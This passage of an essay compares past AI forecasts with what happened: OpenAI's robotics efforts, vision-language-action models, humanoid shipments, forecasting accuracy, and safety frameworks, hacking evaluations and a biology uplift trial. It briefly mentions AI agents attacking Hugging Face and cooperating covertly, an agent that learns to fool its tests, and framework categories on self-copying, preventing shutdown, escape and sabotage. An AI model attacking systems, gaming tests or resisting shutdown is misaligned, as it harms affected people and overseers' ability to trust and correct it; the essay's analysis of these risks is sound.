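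The hand was unreliable, however. According to OpenAI, it succeeded 60 percent of the time when the cube needed 15 rotations and 20 percent of the time for the hardest scrambles, which need 26. *Cube Controversy*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that an attempt failed if the hand stalled or dropped the cube. Small risks add up over a long task. A hand that completes each rotation 94 percent of the time will complete 26 in a row only about 20 percent of the time (0.94²⁶ ≈ 0.20). Housework also consists of long sequences of steps, and one mistake, such as dropping a plate, can spoil the result.

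### Why OpenAI closed the team

OpenAI stopped its robotics research in October 2020. The public found out in July 2021, when Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder who had led the work, mentioned it on a podcast.

Zaremba's main reason was that robotics did not have enough data. He said OpenAI made "gigantic progress" wherever it had access to data. The team had expected to go far with reinforcement learning on data the robots generated themselves, but Zaremba had since come to believe that pretraining, in which a model first learns from a large body of existing material, gave models "100 times cheaper 'IQ points'". He still believed in the team's approach and thought OpenAI would have continued if it had been a robotics company. Oitzman (2021), in *OpenAI abandons robotics research*, adds that Zaremba thought the work might resume once there were powerful video models, which needed far more computing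 than text models.

Far more training data existed for language than for robotics. People had already written billions of web pages and lines of computer code, and OpenAI could train on them without paying anyone to produce more. Nobody had kept a comparable record of how people move their fingers, or how hard they press, when they wash dishes. OpenAI had used the 13,000 simulated years to train one robot hand to manipulate one toy, whereas GPT-3, released in 2020, could translate, summarise and answer questions without separate training for each.

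Language models also had customers by early 2021, when more than 300 apps were using GPT-3 and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day. VentureBeat suggested that economics had influenced the decision, since robotics needs a lot of capital and Microsoft was paying to license OpenAI's language technology. OpenAI said its reason was faster progress with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that later helped turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT.

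OpenAI had largely achieved its language goal by the end of 2022, but it never produced the household robot. Its progress on games was partial, because its OpenAI Five system beat the world champions at *Dota 2* in 2019 but could play no other game.

### How language models came to move robots

The founders were right that the projects would help one another, though mainly it was language research that helped robotics. *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) traces this to April 2022, when Google researchers released a system called SayCan. Its language model broke a request into small steps. To clean up a spill, for example, a robot would first have to get a rag and then go to the spill. The model had learned from text that a placemat would make a poor rag, but it could not move an arm. Separate software controlled the robot's movements, which proved to be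 a bigger obstacle than planning.

In 2023 Google researchers combined the two jobs in RT-2, which they called a vision-language-action model. They took a model already trained on images and text and trained it further on 130,000 demonstrations by robots. RT-2 takes in an instruction and a picture from the robot's camera, and produces a short string of numbers that specify where the gripper should go and how it should turn. The robot makes that small movement, the camera takes another picture, and the model produces the next string. A language model already predicts the next piece of a text, so the researchers could treat the numbers as more text to predict.

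This method explains much of why AI systems could use language before they could do housework. A vision-language-action model learns what a banana is, or what "tidy" means, from pictures and text, and needs robot data mainly to learn how to move. Until good models of text and images existed, roboticists had no such model to build on.

The largest version of RT-2 ran on four AI chips outside the robot and could issue only one to three commands a second. Later systems plan a short sequence of small movements at a time, which makes their motion faster and smoother.

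Today's humanoids still need demonstrations. People usually provide these by steering a robot by remote control, or by moving one arm while a second arm copies it. They repeat an activity of 10 to 30 seconds hundreds of times, and a network learns to imitate the recordings. OpenAI's first attempt at robotics had ended for lack of such data. In February 2025, OpenAI began setting up a laboratory in San Francisco to collect it. Within a year it had about 100 data collectors working in three shifts, according to ifeng's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026), a Chinese report on the team's closure.

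### The second robotics team

Accounts differ on when OpenAI returned to robotics. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, dates the new team to 2024, when OpenAI agreed to develop AI models for the startup Figure's humanoid robots. The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots* dates the team's rebuilding to January 2025. Figure ended the partnership in February 2025 and said it would develop its own AI.

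Around the start of June 2026, Altman announced a division called OpenAI Robotics. Its robots would first help specialists build infrastructure, and in the long run OpenAI imagined "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need". This was far more ambitious than the basic housework of 2016, and it also had no date. In October, *OpenAI is building a humanoid robot* (Parvez, 2026) reported that Altman thought the robot's "brain" was harder to make than its body. Altman hoped to demonstrate the robot publicly for the first time in 2027.

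The division lasted less than six months. On 13 November OpenAI confirmed that it had moved the robotics researchers into its main research group and the hardware staff into its product group. It said the change would speed up robotics. At the start of the year, its researchers had expected to build on Sora, OpenAI's video generator, much as Zaremba had suggested in 2021. They changed their minds when general models, including GPT-6 Astra, proved able to control robots directly.

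OpenAI also had financial reasons to reorganise. It reportedly lost $10.9 billion on its operations in the latest quarter, it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Altman had told staff to abandon "side quests". But there was also evidence for the technical reason. 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队* ("OpenAI disbands its robotics team"), cites a test by the chipmaker Nvidia on RoboLab-120, a set of 120 simulated handling tasks. Astra succeeded 66.3 percent of the time when it issued movements directly and 74.8 percent when it worked through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Specialised robot models succeeded 51 percent of the time.

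Not everyone thinks general models will replace specialised ones. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, argued that companies with robots on factory floors collect data about those sites that general datasets can't reproduce (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI bets general models can replace robot brains*). Robots also need to keep working safely when their connection to a distant data centre fails, and Astra is far too large to run on the robot itself.

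### Chores in late 2026

The results so far depend heavily on the task and on whether the robot is real.

| Task | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | Real arm, GPT-6 Astra | 19 of 20 attempts |
| Fit a round puzzle piece into its slot | Real arm, GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 20 attempts |
| Put a dish in a dishwasher rack | Simulated humanoid, several language models | 5 dishes in 90 attempts |
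| Put laundry in a washing machine | Simulated humanoid, several language models | No garment in the machine |

The figures for the real arm come from Huxiu's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026) ("Is the OpenAI of robotics OpenAI itself?"). Astra chose where the gripper should go, and conventional software calculated the angle of each joint. A bowl is wide enough to allow an error of a few centimetres, but a puzzle slot is not. A person who misses the slot slides the piece around until it drops in, which takes a sense of contact and force.

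Astra was also very slow. Huxiu's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026), on the 50 days after Astra's release, reports that a single decision took 18.56 seconds in one test. In another, putting a pen in a pen holder took four hours and cost $55. The same article mentions a BMW production line that loads a part every 37 seconds, enough time for about two such decisions.

Astra may be more useful as a supervisor for now. In one experiment, a vision-language-action model proposed movements and Astra checked them before the robot made them, which raised the success rate from 5.83 to 25.83 percent without retraining. According to Huxiu's article on the leading laboratories' plans, *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026), most people at IROS, a large robotics conference held that autumn, expected general and specialised models to divide the work in a similar way.

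The household results come from Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?*, published on 25 November 2026. Each language model controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, by writing and running code. The model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep its notes and programs. It then attempted each task in ten new scenes, with different rooms, lighting and layouts.

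GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts. It made no mistakes playing a melody on a toy piano or doing a sum on an abacus. Every model could walk the robot to its goal, but none could reliably load a dishwasher, and none got a single sock or shirt into the drum. This fits Moravec's paradox, except that walking was easy too. The models had no special training in housework, though, so their failure doesn't show how well a specialised robot would do.

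Specialised robots do fold laundry. In November 2025 Physical Intelligence, a startup in San Francisco, reported that a robot using its latest model had folded unfamiliar clothes in a home for more than two hours without interruption. No robot has yet folded clothes as fast as a shop employee, the speed the 2016 survey required. None of these results measures how often a robot could wash, dry and fold a full basket of laundry in an ordinary home.

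Companies that sell home robots have relied on people to do what the robots can't. In October 2025 1X, which OpenAI had invested in, began taking orders for a $20,000 humanoid called NEO. If it can't do a chore, the owner can let a 1X employee see through its cameras and operate it remotely. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that every humanoid company's plans for customers' homes involved an operator like this, and that at live demonstrations people controlled all the handling of objects remotely. The operator moves the robot's arms, whereas Waymo's remote staff only advise its cars. This arrangement can get the dishes done and gives the company recordings for training, but the customer is paying for a person's labour and letting a stranger look around the house.

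Wang Xingxing, the founder of Unitree, is more optimistic. In October 2026 he said that his greatest mistake had been not believing in AI enough, and that robots might tidy a room on command by the end of 2026 or in 2027. He has a commercial interest in this forecast because he sells the robots, but it will soon be easy to check.

### Who buys humanoids

Sales of humanoids have grown much faster than their ability to do household tasks. Manufacturers shipped more than 22,000 humanoids worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier, according to a count by the market research firm Counterpoint reported in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速* (杨, 2026). Two Chinese companies shipped most of them, with about 9,700 from AgiBot and more than 7,000 from Unitree.

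More than 60 percent of the robots went to entertainment and commercial shows, or to research, education and data collection. About 19 percent guided visitors and customers. Manufacturing took 13 percent and warehouses 5 percent, together about 4,000 machines. Counterpoint did not list housework among the main uses. Some of the demand comes from companies that buy humanoids to record the data they need to make humanoids useful.

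Firms differ on how many humanoids shipped in 2025. Omdia counted about 13,000 and IDC about 18,000, while Counterpoint's figures imply about 16,000. One difficulty is deciding which robots count as humanoids. Counterpoint's total includes Galbot, whose robots have two arms but move on wheels. Brooks predicted in 2025 that companies would replace the legs with wheels and still call the machines humanoids.

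Counterpoint expects shipments to pass 50,000 for the whole of 2026. Brooks cites the head of one humanoid company who said its robots would be in 10 percent of American households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots.

### Will robot hands stay clumsy?

In March 2025 Brooks predicted that "deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He has built humanoids since 1992, and his former company Rethink Robotics sold factories thousands of humanoids with arms but no legs. He also has a commercial interest in the question, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots and has had to persuade investors that humanoids won't soon make its robots obsolete.

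Brooks argues in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* that companies are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla planned to train their robots on video of people doing chores. Video records where the fingers go but not how hard they press or when an object begins to slip. Remote control captures little more, because the operator feels almost nothing of what the robot touches. People depend on this information. Brooks describes an experiment in which a volunteer took about four times as long to light a match after researchers numbed their fingertips.

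Brooks argues that the successes of learning from large amounts of data in speech and images relied on earlier engineering, so they don't show that enough data will make up for what is missing here. Telephone engineers had spent decades finding out which parts of a sound people need to understand speech, and speech recognition programs received the signal in a form that preserved those parts. Nobody has done the equivalent for touch. Brooks is confident that companies have the wrong data and are trying to learn the wrong thing from it, but he is less sure that learning itself is the wrong approach.

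His colleague Benjie Holson, whom he quotes, explains why robots can still fold laundry. Folding a towel or T-shirt takes only pinching and pulling, the robot can see whether its grip has worked, and an error of one to three centimetres does no harm. This may be why videos of household robots so often show them folding towels.

Roboticists who disagree can point to OpenAI's own robot hand, Dactyl, which turned its block without any touch sensors, using only the positions of its fingertips and the block. In December 2025 Physical Intelligence reported that its robots, which have simple two-fingered grippers, had made a peanut butter sandwich and washed a greasy frying pan, two of the tasks that Holson had proposed as tests of dexterity. Figure put touch sensors in the fingertips of the robot it introduced in October 2025, which addresses part of Brooks's complaint but also suggests that the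 complaint had some merit.

The history of language models is another reason for caution. Brooks admits that they did not need the physical experience he had expected them to need, so an argument that machines lack an essential ingredient has failed before. But people had written a great deal about the world, so text contained much of what the models seemed to be missing. Video contains far less information about force, although a model can infer some from how a sponge flattens or a shirt stretches.

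On present evidence, Brooks is right about the weakness. Astra's results, 19 blocks in the bowl and two puzzle pieces in the slot, are what one would expect from his argument. It is less certain that the weakness will last until 2036, because companies have ten years to develop better sensors and collect data from them, and some of the limits Brooks listed in January 2026 were already out of date. For example, he wrote that humanoids could not get up after a fall, but Unitree's G1 had done so in 2025.

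Brooks's forecast will also be hard to grade, because "pathetic" has no agreed measure and he allows that dexterity "may improve markedly" in the meantime. Holson's 15 tasks, which any eight-year-old can do, would make a better test. In one, a humanoid has to hang up a man's dress shirt that starts with one sleeve inside out, and fasten at least one button.

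## What the forecasts got wrong, and what they got right

The forecasters' mistakes varied across the seven cases. Some predicted the right machine but the wrong date, others expected skills to arrive in the wrong order, and a few forecasters were largely right.

| Case | Form expected | Form that came | Error in timing | Error in order | What was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI out of control | Armed humanoids (press), bodiless superintelligence (researchers) | Software agents well short of superintelligence | Few gave dates | Covert cooperation came before any intelligence explosion | Software can do serious harm without a body |
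| Autonomous weapons | Cheap drones that choose their targets | Cheap drones that people mostly fly | Small for feasibility | Mass production came before independence | Price, numbers and an arms race |
| Tools and agents | Advisers, agents or specialised services | Chatbots, then general agents | Few gave dates | Many expected learning from reward to come before language | Customers wanted agents |
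| 2016 survey | Software and robots at similar dates | Text, code and mathematics, then a running robot | Mathematics decades too late, laundry at least five years too early | Laundry before simple Python | School essays and the 5 km race |
| Jobs | Machines for manual and clerical work | Language models for desk work | Not yet due | Cooks before programmers | Clerical work was exposed |
| Driverless cars | Cars that need no help anywhere | City taxis with remote advisers | Executives years too early, Brooks too late on one service | Brooks expected cities to adapt first | Brooks on slow spread |
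| OpenAI's robot | A household robot, alongside two software projects | Language models, then humanoids for shows and research | No date given | None, since the founders did not rank the projects | The projects helped one another |

The survey and the job rankings fit the common claim that everyone expected robots and got chatbots. The argument over tools and agents doesn't, because it was about software from the start. Neither does the warning about weapons, since cheap drones did arrive.

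### Hands before words

Many machine learning researchers and some economists expected machines to acquire manual skills before language and reasoning. Roboticists were less likely to make this mistake because they knew Moravec's paradox, which holds that perception and movement are harder to automate than reasoning. Labour economists such as David Autor also doubted that manual jobs would be easy to automate.

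The researchers also ranked software tasks poorly against one another, so a bias towards robots doesn't fully explain their mistake. Alexander compared the order in which the 2022 survey's respondents expected AI to reach the milestones with the order in which it had reached them by 2023. He found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. The respondents expected AI to beat the best human players of *Angry Birds*, a phone game that needs no robot, before it reached any other milestone, but no AI had done so when Alexander wrote.

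### Demonstrations and products

The people who mistook a demonstration for a nearly finished product were mainly car executives and those who believed them. Journalists made a similar mistake when they reported Frey and Osborne's estimate of what machines could do as a count of jobs that robots would take. The 2016 survey avoided this mistake by asking only whether a task would be feasible.

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, explained the delay to Dwarkesh Patel in an October 2025 interview, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. Waymo had given him a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, and he thought the product was very close. He now calls the work that remained a "march of nines", in which each step in reliability, to 90 percent, then 99, then 99.9, takes about as much work as the one before. If that is right, reaching 90 percent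 is only a fifth of the work of reaching 99.999 percent. Nobody has measured this engineer's rule of thumb, but it fits the eight years between Brooks's ride in a Google car and the first public service.

The expectation of slow adoption fits language models less well, since ChatGPT reached mass use almost immediately after its release. Brooks had explained the difference in 2017, when he wrote that deploying another copy of a program costs almost nothing and a website can withdraw a faulty feature within hours, whereas many of the cars people were buying that year would still be on the road in 2040.

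Brooks also warned against inferring broad competence from a single performance. A 2017 program might correctly label a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park, but it couldn't say whether a person can eat a Frisbee. Chatbots now answer such questions easily, but the warning still holds for robots. A robot that can outrun every human may be unable to hang up a shirt.

### Building in isolation

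The people who expected developers to build a powerful AI in private, and only then decide whether to let it out, mostly worked on the risks of superintelligence. Bostrom's story of a "seed" AI that improves itself before anyone outside notices follows this pattern, as does the idea of a confined oracle.

Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, later summed up the "conventional past wisdom" on avoiding an intelligence explosion as a list of things not to do. *Four Don’t Dos That We Already Did With AI* lists them as teaching a powerful AI to write programs, giving it internet access, opening it to other people's software through a public interface, and racing rivals to build it.

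Companies had already done all four things when Tegmark drew up the list, and because it was advice, events couldn't prove it false. But it is easiest to follow for a developer who has one finished system and can choose what to do with it. Real developers connected weak systems to the internet because customers found them useful, and made them stronger year by year, so there was never an obvious day to stop.

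In 2017 Brooks complained that film-makers, and many AI researchers, imagined a world in which only one thing had changed. In *Bicentennial Man*, for example, a walking, talking robot serves breakfast to a man who is reading a printed newspaper. Brooks expected people to have long experience of lesser machines before a superintelligence existed, and thought they would adjust both the machines and the world along the way. He was right that the lesser machines would come first. But OpenAI was slow to notice its own agents' attack on Hugging Face, which suggests that the adjustment has been patchier. The older picture was not entirely wrong either, because most of those agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release.

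Gwern and Drexler did not share the assumption. They disagreed about agents, but both expected companies to sell AI while they were improving it.

### Who foresaw language models?

Yudkowsky, Bostrom and the Future of Life Institute correctly said that a dangerous AI would not need a body. Etzioni was also right when he argued in 1993 that software was a good enough environment for an intelligent agent. They deserve more credit than the claim may seem to merit today, because well-informed people disagreed at the time.

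In July 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Lex Fridman in *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* that five or ten years earlier he would have expected a machine to need a robot body, or at least simulated actions, to understand everyday physics, such as what happens when someone pushes a glass off a table. He found it "pretty surprising" that Google's video generator Veo 3 seemed to have learned a good deal of this by watching. A realistic video of a falling glass is weaker evidence of understanding than a correct prediction about a real one. But Hassabis's change of mind is still useful evidence, because his laboratory had become known for training agents to act.

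The claim that an AI needs no body does not imply any particular way of building one. A bodiless superintelligence could have come from a program that rewrote itself, from reinforcement learning in a simulated world or from a copy of a human brain. In an online dialogue, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether he had made any predictions between about 2008 and 2015 of what AI would be able to do before it reached general intelligence. Yudkowsky could not think of any, and added that his view of the future was not supposed to supply them. He and his colleagues had always assumed that a superintelligence would understand language, but they did not expect programs to write as well as GPT-3 long before AI could match human scientists.

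Almost nobody else foresaw it either. Ngo remembers "Paul", presumably Paul Christiano, being optimistic about language at OpenAI in the summer of 2018, about six months before OpenAI announced GPT-2. Ngo doesn't know how far the internal work had got by then, so the optimism may have come partly from inside knowledge. The researchers surveyed in 2016 came close on school essays, but they weren't asked how AI would come to write them.

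At OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent that operated web pages with a keyboard and mouse, as computer-using agents do today, but the training method was wrong. The agent learned by reinforcement from scratch. An agent that presses keys at random almost never completes a booking form, so it almost never gets a reward to learn from. Today's agents start from a language model that can already interpret a form. Karpathy calls the years that he and others spent on agents trained from scratch, mostly on games, "a misstep".

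He says this with hindsight. In 2016 nobody had a language model good enough to start from. The most common error of the decade was failing to see that training on human text could produce general ability, but it was also the most excusable. Expecting machines to do laundry before they could write Python was a more avoidable mistake, since Moravec had published his warning in 1988.

### Why software went first

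Language models had far more data to learn from than robots did. *From Tokens to States* (2026) compares about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text with about a billion samples, each recording an action and what happened before and after it. That is a ratio of 10,000 to one. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) puts the ratio at 200,000 to one for Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot recordings from many laboratories. The first ratio is smaller because it also counts data from sources such as driving simulators and games. A sample of robot movement isn't equivalent to a token of text, so these ratios show only roughly how large the gap is.

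*Teach and Grow* (Nie, Liu and Wang, 2026) points out that robot data does not exist until somebody runs a robot or a simulator. The conditions a robot must handle also multiply. Ten cup positions, ten kinds of lighting and ten materials make 1,000 combinations, and practicing with each condition separately doesn't cover them all.

*The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) reports a further difficulty raised by the roboticist Ken Goldberg. He argues that useful data will accumulate only once engineers have combined learning with older methods well enough for robots to work reliably. Robots would then have to be useful before they could gather the data that makes them useful.

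Web data helps with part of the problem. *Physical AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers removed the web data from the training of a robot model called π0.5. The robot did about as well as before on familiar tasks in a mock home, but worse with new kinds of objects.

Software is also cheaper to copy. Karpathy, who is otherwise wary of claims that software will spread quickly, agreed with Patel about this and said, figuratively, that bits are "a million times easier" than anything that touches the physical world.

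Software's work is also easier to check than a robot's, because a computer can mark a program or a proof automatically. Checking whether a robot has cleaned a plate takes a camera and a second program that can recognise grease, or a person to look.

The last advantage is that many mistakes in software can be undone. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time. Its chance of completing the whole task is 0.99²⁰, or about 82 percent. Now suppose it can detect a failed attempt, restore the files to their original state and try again, making up to three attempts in all. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.18³, or about 0.6 percent, so the agent succeeds about 99.4 percent of the time without becoming more skilful at any single step.

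A robot that washes dishes with the same skill is stuck at 82 percent if its mistakes break plates, because it can't restore a plate even if it detects the failure.

The calculation overstates software's success rate for two reasons. First, attempts by the same model are not independent, because a model that has misunderstood the task is likely to misunderstand it again. Second, the agent has to notice its failures. If it misses one in ten and submits the faulty work, its success rate falls from 99.4 to about 97.4 percent, and an agent that has learned to fool its tests will miss more than one in ten.

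Some software mistakes are also permanent. Karpathy disputes the idea that the risk of fatal errors makes driving special. A coding error can let thieves steal the personal details of hundreds of millions of people, and the theft can't be undone. But a programmer can usually keep an agent away from real customers until its work has passed tests, whereas a car is in real traffic as soon as it leaves the test track.

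Some physical tasks allow second attempts, and machines have done better at those. A robot that folds a towel badly can shake it out and start again. If a drone misses its target, an army can send another. If three drones each have an independent 50 percent chance of hitting a target, the chance that at least one hits it is 87.5 percent.

These advantages usually come together, which makes it hard to say which mattered most. Driverless car companies could record as much driving as they were willing to pay for, but the cars still took a decade to reach the public, so a shortage of data can't fully explain the delay. The consequences of a mistake probably explain much of the rest, and household robots face both problems.

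### How people usually do at forecasting technology

What happened in the 2010s was the opposite of what one might expect from studies of older forecasts. In 1967 the book *The Year 2000*, by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener, listed 100 technical innovations that might appear by the end of the century. Richard Albright later had a panel of eight experts judge these forecasts, according to Open Philanthropy (2017), a grant-making organisation. Albright (2002) found that the forecasts about computers and communication were about 80 percent correct, while those in every other field were less than about 50 percent correct.

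Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon*, found a similar gap. They collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about the weapons and equipment of 2020 and asked ten senior army scientists to score the accuracy of each from 0 to 1. Forecasts about gathering and handling information averaged 0.87, and those about physical things such as guns, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65.

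In the 2016 survey, the worst errors concerned software. Albright thought earlier forecasters, unlike the 2016 respondents, had done well on computers because the trends in computing power and price were already visible in 1967 and then continued. This may also explain the 2016 errors. The trend that mattered most after 2016 was the steady improvement of language models as developers gave them more text and computing power. It had barely begun at the time of the survey, so the respondents had no trend to extrapolate.

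Older studies don't agree on a simple split between information and physical things, either. Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that forecasts about computers and about autonomous or robotic technologies were both more accurate than the rest, but could not explain why. They also found that experts predict whether something will happen better than when, and that forecasts put events too late as often as too early. Forecasters in the 2010s also erred in both directions, but not at random. They tended to expect robots with skilled hands and driverless cars too early, and software that could do mathematics and write code too late.

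The measured accuracy of forecasts depends heavily on how they are scored. Kott and Perconti counted a technology as real if somebody had built and tested it, offered it for sale or used it experimentally, and the average score for all 81 forecasts was 0.76. By that rule, driverless taxis were real by 2020. Fye et al. were stricter about dates and, according to Kott and Perconti, accepted a forecast only if the event came within 30 percent of the predicted waiting time, so a ten-year forecast had to come true between years 7 and 13. By that rule, 38 to 39 percent of forecasts looking up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14 percent of longer ones.

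Of the six best-known tasks in the 2016 survey, only the running race and the school essay came within the range that the stricter rule permits. Simple Python, the Putnam competition and, if it counts as met, the theorem milestone came too early, and laundry is already too late. Two successes out of six is close to the usual rate for such forecasts. Six tasks are too few to say more, but they give no reason to think AI researchers were unusually bad at forecasting.

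### Problems with judging forecasts afterwards

Anyone who chooses cases in 2026 already knows that language models came before household robots, and can easily pick forecasts that make the surprise look larger or smaller. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* finds that in most arguments about long-range forecasting, people who think it is possible list old predictions that came true, and skeptics list famous failures. The seven cases are a better guide to the kinds of error people made than to how common each kind was.

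Studies that start from a list of predictions overlook technologies that nobody predicted. Kott and Perconti acknowledge this limitation in their own study, and they consider failing to predict a technology as serious as making a false prediction. In a similar study of the 2010s, a forecaster who never mentioned language models could still score highly.

Vague wording makes forecasts hard to judge, even when the cases are chosen fairly. One forecast from 1964 said that by 2000 automation would have moved on from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Open Philanthropy asks how many services count as many, and whether a machine that could only pass an intelligence test would have a high IQ. A generous judge could say that the chess computers of the 1990s met the second half of this prediction, while a strict judge could say that nothing had met either half by 2000.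 The open letter's phrase about autonomous weapons, "within years, not decades", is only a little easier to judge.

Forecasters also seldom gave probabilities. Someone who is right half the time has done well if they claimed 50 percent confidence but badly if they claimed 90. Judges can make this worse by removing the qualifications forecasters did give. Kott and Perconti turned statements that a technology was possible if research went well into statements that it would exist by 2020. Critics do the same when they grade Bostrom's takeover scenario or OpenAI's household robot project as a forecast.

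Robots are now improving quickly, partly because of the software that advanced faster than they did. Nie and colleagues built a system in which GPT-6 Astra and Codex direct a robot's tools, check the result of each stage and choose how to recover if it fails. The system learns a task from a few successful examples that people show it, without retraining. It succeeded 99.9 percent of the time on a standard set of simulated handling tasks and 92.4 percent when the researchers varied the conditions. Without examples, it could complete some tasks but not reliably, and Nie and colleagues warn that letting it explore freely on a real robot is risky.

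Kitchen tasks are still much easier for robots in simulation than in a real kitchen. But if robots are doing ordinary housework by 2030, they will have arrived less than eight years after ChatGPT. Forecasters who expected the robots first would still have had the order wrong, though the gap might look small to someone judging the forecasts in 2050.

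## What this means for threat models today

Most current accounts of serious harm from AI begin with software, and some involve only software. For example, an AI can break into a company over a network, but it needs a person or a robot to grow a virus or guard a parliament.

The leading AI companies publish safety frameworks that name dangerous abilities and set thresholds for strengthening safeguards. The table lists six widely discussed threats, the steps in each that require a physical body, and which of three companies have set a threshold for each threat.

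| Threat | Links that need a body | Companies with a threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | None, unless the target is cut off from every network | OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Biological weapons | Getting materials, laboratory work, release | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Persuasion | None | Google DeepMind |
| Automated AI research | Making chips, building data centres and power plants | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
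| Loss of control | None for escape or sabotage, a great many for surviving without people | Anthropic, Google DeepMind |
| Seizure of power by a small group | Armed force | None specifically |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. An earlier version also tracked persuasion and model autonomy. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the revision added "research" categories, such as whether a model can copy itself or prevent its own shutdown. OpenAI studies these without setting thresholds. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers weapons, hacking, manipulation, AI research and misalignment, according to the analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

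Neither company has a category for robotics, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does mention it. One of the policy's thresholds concerns AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields where fast progress might upset the balance of power, such as energy, robotics, weapons development and AI. For now Anthropic evaluates only AI research, because that field suits present systems and is easier to assess. The threshold concerns AI that designs robots, so an AI that merely controlled them very well would not reach it.

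### Hacking

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company considered the model so good at hacking that it gave it to selected organisations so they could secure their software. Some people suspected that the model's abilities were exaggerated. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, collected the public evidence and separated two skills that a cyberattack combines. The attacker has to find a flaw in some software, then develop an exploit, which uses the flaw to make the software do something it shouldn't.

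For exploits, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared each model's score with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Twenty-one organisations recorded 142 percent more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262 percent more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, and raised four false alarms. Curl's maintainers had reportedly already scanned it with other AI tools. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage at finding flaws is mostly that it raises fewer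 false alarms and better judges which flaws matter.

An actual attack takes many steps. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks of this kind. Mythos Preview completed one simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Cooling Tower imitates an industrial control system, the sort of software that runs pumps and valves. A program can use such a system to do physical damage with the victim's own machinery. The Stuxnet worm damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant this way, although somebody probably had to carry it inside on a USB drive.

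OpenAI's highest threshold for hacking, "Critical", covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or one that can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out this level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. Although it had not established that Astra was at this level, the company paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements.

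### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Biological weapons are the threat where manual work most obviously matters, and the one with the best experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without instruction on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks used a harmless virus that doctors use in gene therapy.

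Seventy-seven participants, chosen at random, could use the internet and language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. The staff who assessed the results did not know who was in which group.

Four people with language models (5.2 percent) completed the three central tasks, as did five people without them (6.6 percent). The models seemed to help with growing cells, where 69 percent of people with them succeeded compared with 55 percent of those without, though the gap could be due to chance. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that access to a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent interval ran from 0.74, which would mean that the models made success less likely, to 2.62. People with models also got further through most of the procedures, even when they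 did not finish.

The trial was too small given how rare success was. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without models and 40 percent with them. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. The result is decent evidence against a very large effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

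The details only partly support the conclusion that manual skill was the bottleneck. Growing cells was supposed to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, but both groups did much better at it than expected. When participants had to assemble DNA, much of the trouble came from the models' wrong answers, which better models could fix without any robot. However, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which suggests that people learn manual work better by watching it than by reading about it.

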